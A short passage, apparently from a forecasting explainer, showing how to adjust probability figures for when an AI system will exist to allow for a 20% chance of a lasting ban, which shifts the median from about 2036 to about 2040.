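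The sample question asks when such a system *will* exist, so forecasters have to allow for a ban. Suppose the figures in the last table don't account for a ban, and a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of one that starts before the milestone is reached and lasts beyond 2042. Each figure in the last column then falls by a fifth, and the median moves from about 2036 to about 2040.
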